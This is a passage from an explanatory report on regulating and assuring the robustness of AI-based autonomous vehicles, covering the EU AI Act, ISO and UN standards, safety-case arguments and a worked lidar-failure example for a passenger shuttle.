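The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which applies to many kinds of product, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Under Article 15, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but it does not mention computing limits.

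The provider has to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't specify how high they have to be or which failures they have to cover. The shuttle's overall recall of 94.05%, from the first section, would look good in the instructions but wouldn't show its failure in glare. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Glare would be one of these, though the Act doesn't expressly require a separate score for it.

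These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law entered into force in July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026).

Article 15 will not apply directly to the shuttle either. The Act leaves the requirements for type-approved vehicles to vehicle law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Until it does, the shuttle's manufacturer has no duty to declare an accuracy figure under Article 15. The 2024 text placed machinery among the products that Article 15 covers directly, but this was disputed in the negotiations over the amendments,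 so machine builders need to check the amended list.

The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-2 to explain in more practical terms what Article 15 means by accuracy and robustness. If they publish the standard and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. Following the draft does not yet give providers that presumption.

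Internationally, the ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys the available methods, and part 2, from 2023, covers formal ones, which use mathematical proof instead of examples. A typical property to prove is that no small change to an input x alters the model's answer f:

$$\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

Here i indexes the pixels, x′ is the altered image and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a proof might cover an ε of 2, but low sun can raise a dark pixel from 90 to 255, a change of 165. Such a proof is useful for slight noise but does not apply to the shuttle's white image or missing lidar. The statistical methods planned for part 3 are closer to the tests with failed sensors.

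ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in safety functions and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing functional-safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The shuttle's fusion network would at best belong in Class II. The report also describes arrangements in which a conventional component supervises the AI, much as the simple controller does in Simplex. As a technical report, it contains only guidance, which a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn into requirements.

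### Where the rules require a measurement

A process requirement makes the manufacturer look for failures and justify its answers, which suits hazards that nobody listed beforehand. However, careful and careless manufacturers can produce similar documents. Results from a measured requirement are easier to compare, but they can miss conditions the test leaves out, as when the test uses a cylinder on a clean warehouse floor. In the table, a declared figure is one the manufacturer must publish but that doesn't have to meet a set minimum.

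| Document | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 | Lost or degraded sensors | Computing limits | Process or measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | 2018 edition | Faults | Upper estimates of time and memory | Process, plus hardware-failure targets |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Published 2022 | Degradation | Only as a cause of hazards | Process; manufacturer sets the target |
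| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Published 2024 | Resulting AI errors | Move to the onboard computer | Process |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 | Both, in the safety case | Timing | Process |
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturers, where a country applies it | In force 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Any failure of driving ability within the domain | Reporting of lost capability | Mainly process |
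| UN Global Regulation 26 | Governments | Established; needs national law | Much as in 185 | Much as in 185 | Mainly process |
| UN Regulation 157 | Makers of lane-keeping systems | In force | Must recognise a shortened range | No separate limit | Measured: 46 m at 60 km/h |
| EU 2022/1426 | Makers of driverless vehicles | In force | Detect faults and respond | No separate limit | Process; indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
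| IEC TS 62998-1 | Voluntary | Published 2019 | Stated environmental limits, confidence information | No separate limit | Both: performance classes |
| ISO 10218, ISO 3691-4 | Voluntary | 2025 and 2023 editions | Safety functions with set reliability | Through stopping performance | Both: ISO 3691-4 has detection tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers and sellers of machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Faults must not create a hazard | Only through general duties | Process |
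| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to faults and errors | None | Process, plus a declared figure |
| prEN 18229-2 | Nobody yet | Draft | Robustness in general | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 24029, TR 5469 | Voluntary | Partly published | Robustness methods, supervision of AI | No set limit | Methods and guidance |

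## Making the safety case and specifying a robustness standard

Most current rules let manufacturers choose their own limits, so a manufacturer has to explain in its safety case why those limits are strict enough. The case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle recognises the loss of its lidar within one second". Test results, calculations and analyses serve as evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence, together with stated assumptions, to the claim. Without the argument, 300 successful test reports prove little, because a reader cannot tell whether the tests covered the conditions that matter.

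*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable structures for arguing that an autonomous machine is safe. Version 1.1, issued by the University of York in July, mainly revises the stage on verification. The top claim in SACE is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Engineers divide this into one claim about the conditions the machine is designed for and another about what happens when it leaves them. They then work down through the design, showing at each level that the design meets its safety requirements and that its possible failures are under control.

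SACE also marks the points where a reader might doubt the argument itself. For example, if engineers claim they have dealt with every hazardous scenario on their list, they need a separate argument that the list is complete.

In one SACE example, which closely matches the shuttle's speed table, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. Hawkins and colleagues call this a reduced operating domain, the normal operating conditions with extra limits that apply after a failure.

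SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three comparisons with human drivers, none of which won majority support. They also point out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it.

### One branch of the shuttle's safety case

The designers cannot prove literally that "loss of lidar at night does not lead to a collision with a pedestrian", because a person can always step out a metre in front of a moving vehicle. They therefore need to claim a rate. If at most one lidar loss in 1,000 leads to a collision, and lidar is lost once in 10,000 hours, there would be at most 10⁻⁷ such collisions per hour of night driving. Not every collision at the shuttle's speeds would be fatal, so the death rate from this cause would be below the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

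The designers can divide this allowance equally between two periods. In the first, the shuttle slows from 8 to 4.5 metres per second, which takes 2.6 seconds, including the detection delay, and covers the 18 metres calculated earlier. If we assume that the shuttle hits every pedestrian who steps into the road during that time, a pedestrian can be allowed to step out in only one loss in 2,000, or about once in 87 minutes of night driving. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, 4.3 hours of recordings in which no pedestrian steps out would support that limit, provided the recordings are representative of the route. For example, recordings from a quiet Tuesday would not be enough for a route past bars that close late on Fridays.

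In the second period, the shuttle uses its camera to drive to the next stop, at most 600 metres away. If a pedestrian gets in its way on one such trip in 20, the shuttle can be allowed to respond wrongly in 1% of those cases, which again gives one collision in 2,000 losses. About 300 independent trials without a failure would support the 1% failure rate.

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
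| Detection delay: the shuttle recognises the loss within 1 second | Engineers unplug, freeze and delay the lidar while the computer is hot and fully loaded, and report the slowest result |
| Retained range: the camera detects pedestrians at 10 metres or more | Night-time approaches to adult and child dummies in dark clothes, using the final fusion model without lidar data |
| Reduced speed: the shuttle slows to 4.5 metres per second within about 18 metres and goes no faster | Recorded speeds on wet and dry roads, downhill and with a full load |
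| Worst-case computing time: three frames take at most 0.3 seconds, or the shuttle slows to 3.5 metres per second | The longest time measured under the heaviest load, plus a margin, and a test of the switch to the lower speed |
| Exposure: pedestrians rarely step out while the shuttle is slowing | Recordings of the route on different nights |

The argument has to show that these claims are sufficient together. For a pedestrian walking towards the shuttle at speed w, the camera's range R must cover the shuttle's stopping distance and the distance the pedestrian walks in the meantime:

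$$vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}+w\left(T+\frac{v}{a}\right)\le R$$

With v at 4.5 metres per second, T at 0.5 seconds, a at 2.5 metres per second squared and w at 1.5 metres per second, the left side is 2.25 + 4.05 + 3.45 = 9.75 metres, which leaves a margin of 25 centimetres. An extra 14 milliseconds per frame over the three frames would use up that margin, so the evidence on computing time is essential to this branch. Evidence on the dummies' clothes is also essential, because if the camera detects a person in a dark coat only at 8 metres, the permitted speed has to fall to 3.9 metres per second.

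Regulators also expect evidence about fallback modes. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, from sectors including nuclear power, railways and aviation. Participants wanted an assurance case to cover normal and fallback operation and to state its assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. For the shuttle, one such assumption is that its brakes can slow it at 2.5 m/s² on wet leaves.

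### How doubt adds up

Engineers may be wrong about any of the five claims. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why arguments about AI-based systems remain uncertain. It proposes extending conventional assurance methods within a single framework, but says only that this "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

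A rough calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵ = 77%. Suppose one lidar loss in 1,000 leads to a collision if they are all true, and one in 20 if any is false. The overall probability of a collision after a loss is

$$0.77\times 0.001+0.23\times 0.05\approx 0.012$$

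or about 1 in 80. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence in each claim to 99% would reduce it to about 1 in 290, which is still more than three times the claimed limit. Making an already good camera slightly better would help much less than finding the mistake in the argument.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), defeaters can come from wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence or unforeseen interactions, and they lead to unwarranted confidence if nobody addresses them.

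The shuttle's branch has a serious gap. Suppose the washing pump from the earlier example runs dry, and mud builds up until the lidar detects pedestrians only at 12 metres. The scans still arrive on time and change as the shuttle moves, so the checks for a dead, frozen or late lidar miss the fault. The shuttle continues at 8 metres per second. After detecting a pedestrian at 12 metres, it travels 4 metres before the brakes take hold. With 8 metres left, it hits the pedestrian at √(8² − 2 × 2.5 × 8) = 4.9 metres per second, or 18 km/h. The shuttle can pass every test in the table and still have this collision. The evidence covers only a lidar that has malfunctioned, but the top claim covers "loss of lidar", which includes a lidar too muddy to detect a pedestrian at 16.8 metres, the distance the shuttle needs to stop.

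The designers can repair the argument by defining loss as any condition in which the lidar no longer detects a pedestrian at 16.8 metres. They then need evidence that the shuttle can detect this condition. Comparing the lidar data with mapped landmarks would reveal a gradual build-up of dirt. But if suitable landmarks are 200 metres apart, the shuttle checks only once every 25 seconds, and a passing lorry can cover the window with dirt between checks. A lidar that measures the dirt on its own window, as warehouse safety scanners do, would be better, though engineers would have to test it with real mud.

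Designers may not look very hard for such objections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls building a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", because developers try to make the strongest possible argument for their own system. The paper concerns the most advanced general-purpose AI models, but a shuttle's developers have the same incentive. It proposes searching systematically for defeaters. This takes a lot of work and depends on the analysts' judgement and creativity, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), so two teams may find different objections.

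*Defeater Cards* proposes a standard record for each objection, so that auditors and maintenance staff can see what earlier reviewers found. Such a record could help in the muddy window example, where an engineer who replaces the lidar three years later needs to know that the safety argument depends on its dirt sensor. The proposal has had only an initial validation in two case studies, which is too little to show that these records make systems safer.

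### What a testable standard would specify

A safety case lets the shuttle's manufacturer choose the one-second delay and the 10-metre range. To let a buyer compare two shuttles, a standard would have to specify how to measure these figures and, in some cases, what limits they must meet. The table lists eight requirements. Several start from existing guidance, but the measurements, numbers and example wording are inferred from the calculations and test results in earlier sections. Some of the wording follows sentence patterns recommended in SACE, such as "If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]".

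| Requirement | Measurement | Example wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared failure list | Share of injected failures that produce the declared response | "The manufacturer shall list each sensor failure, its causes and the system's response." | Hawkins and colleagues require the analysis; a common published format is inferred |
| Minimum retained performance by hazard | Range at which the system detects 95% of pedestrians, for each failure | "While a listed failure lasts, the system shall detect 95% of pedestrians before they are too close for it to stop." | Inferred |
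| Maximum detection delay | Time from the start of the failure to the change of mode, in the slowest trial | "If a failure makes the current speed unsafe, then the system shall enter a degraded mode within 1 second." | ISO 26262 requires a time limit; 1 second is inferred |
| Permitted degraded modes | Highest speed and longest distance driven in each mode | "While its lidar is unavailable at night, the shuttle shall not exceed 4.5 m/s or pass the next stop." | Hawkins and colleagues describe such modes; the limits are inferred |
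| Common-cause analysis | Sensors still working after each shared cause | "The manufacturer shall inject each shared cause and report which sensors still work." | Hawkins and colleagues require the analysis; injecting each cause is inferred |
| Final compressed model and hardware | Match between the tested and the sold software, number format, chip and power setting | "The manufacturer shall test the compressed model on the computer it sells, at the highest rated temperature." | Hawkins and colleagues require a representative test platform; the details are inferred |
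| Retesting after updates | Change in range and delay since the approved version | "The manufacturer shall repeat the affected tests before it releases any change to the model, sensors or drivers." | Inferred |
| Field reporting | Failures, delays and wrong responses per 1,000 hours | "The operator shall report when each failure began, when the system recognised it and what followed." | The UN rules require reporting; these contents are inferred |

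The minimum retained performance is a distance because a percentage can rank a less safe system higher. With the camera alone at night, the shuttle keeps 25% of its normal 40-metre range, and those 10 metres are enough at 4.5 metres per second. A vehicle that keeps 40%, or 16 metres, and continues at 8 metres per second cannot stop in time. The 95% detection rate is harder to defend because it still allows the system to miss one pedestrian in 20 at the critical distance. A standards committee might well demand more for children or faster vehicles.

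To meet the failure-list requirement, a manufacturer must list more than broken cables. Hawkins and colleagues recommend searching for data that is "erroneous but credible", which would include the muddy lidar's false reading of an empty road. An assessor could also inject a few failures that are not on the list. If the shuttle responds dangerously to any of them, the list is incomplete.

The rules for degraded modes must also define when the vehicle may leave them. If a loose connector causes the lidar to cut out and recover several times a minute, the shuttle could speed up every time the data returns. Hawkins and colleagues describe similar rapid switching when a machine operates near the limits of its design conditions, and suggest a minimum time before it returns to normal. A simple rule for the shuttle would be to stay in the slow mode until it has stopped and checked the lidar.

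People writing a standard should also be cautious about modes that depend on a person taking over. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking control. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 875 metres in that time, so the manufacturer would have to show that the car's sensors still work well enough to cover that distance.

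Hawkins and colleagues suggest reducing common-cause failures by having separate teams develop the redundant components or by giving each component a different specification. They acknowledge that real diversity is especially hard to achieve in software.

SACE covers only work before deployment, so a standard needs other sources for the last two requirements in the table. Updates pose a practical problem because some developers release software every few weeks. A workable compromise, again inferred, is for the manufacturer to rerun the recorded data for every failure after each update, which takes minutes per failure. If the detection range falls by more than 5%, or if a software driver or sensor has changed, the manufacturer repeats the physical tests. When the shuttle relies on its camera alone, however, a 5% loss is 50 centimetres, twice the available margin, so the limit has to depend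 on the margin.

Field reports can show whether the assumptions in the safety case are right. At the assumed rate of one lidar failure in 10,000 hours, the fleet of 100 shuttles should report about 40 failures a year. If it reports 120, the estimated collision rate triples, even if every shuttle responds as well as it did in the tests. The reports also provide 40 or more real detection delays a year, including delays for failures that no engineer thought to inject. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (2021), called for standardised data collection from automated vehicles, without which comparing these figures between manufacturers is difficult.

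### Fixed thresholds against case-by-case argument

Supporters of thresholds want rules that a regulator can enforce without having to win an argument with the manufacturer's engineers. In the same comments, the NTSB asked for minimum performance standards. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, commented on the draft UN regulation and addressed the data needed for credible oversight. According to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*, it urged regulators to adopt clear, enforceable standards and to evaluate automated systems "as drivers, not merely as vehicle features". Sidley notes that US law already requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. By contrast, one requirement in the draft UN text, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", gives a test engineer nothing to measure.

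One of the two main weaknesses of thresholds is that developers can tune a system to the test, as they can with the corruption benchmarks. Undisclosed tests reduce this problem. If a system fails in 15% of the conditions its developer has not prepared for, it has about a 4% chance of passing all of 20 independent tests in such conditions (0.85²⁰).

The other weakness is that a single number, such as the 46-metre rule for lane-keeping systems, rarely suits every machine. With the same delay and braking as the shuttle, a pavement delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs less than 3 metres to avoid an approaching pedestrian. A 10-metre requirement would make its sensors needlessly expensive.

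Supporters of safety cases value this flexibility. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the University of Warwick's work on safe autonomy, welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused extra work for developers. He also says the rules establish "uniform performance requirements", but Sidley found no quantitative ones in the draft. Developers may therefore face the same questions in every country but different expectations about the answers.

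The quality of a safety case depends on who checks it. One assessor might ask what happens when mud covers the lidar, while another might accept trials done with an unplugged cable. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that reviewers be more independent when the risk is higher. Reviewers of a high-risk system may need to come from another organisation, while independent-minded colleagues may be enough for a low-risk one. The draft UN regulation also required periodic internal and external audits. However, a February 2026 workshop still listed audit procedures and the scope of safety-case documents as open questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN regulation and GTR on automated driving systems* (2026).

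Even a skilled assessor has limited influence if the evidence stays confidential. Koopman (2023) told a US congressional hearing that safety depends on transparency and accountability, and called for independent assessment alongside regulatory oversight and access to the courts. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* proposes an EU agency that would collect data, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings, as agencies already do for aviation, rail and shipping.

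It is probably better to combine the two approaches, with thresholds for a few hazards that almost every mobile machine shares and a safety case for everything else. The rule in the table is a formula rather than a fixed number, and it requires a machine to detect a person in time to stop in every declared failure state. The delivery robot can meet this requirement with cheap short-range sensors, and the shuttle can meet it by slowing down. The safety case would then cover questions that can't be answered with a formula, such as whether the failure list is complete and whether the dummies resemble real pedestrians.

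Small developers would have to do the most testing per vehicle. The shuttle's three forward sensors have 18 possible single failures between them. If each failure needed its own 299 trials of ten minutes, testing would take 897 hours, or about 150 nights of six hours. That is 15 nights per vehicle for a company with 10 shuttles, and about five minutes per vehicle for a company with 10,000.

Testing by degraded mode takes less time. If the 18 failures lead to only three modes, engineers can run 299 trials in each mode, which takes 25 nights, and then a few more trials per failure to check that it triggers the right mode. This saves time only if a mode behaves the same way whichever failure caused it, so the safety case has to justify that assumption.

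Small developers can also share some of the work. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest reference assurance cases that developers could adapt. The regulators at their workshop wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function. A company that assembles ready-made components saves some work but takes on extra responsibility for how they work together. For instance, a lidar supplier can provide the test results for its dirt sensor, but only the shuttle's manufacturer can show that the shuttle slows down when that sensor raises an alarm.
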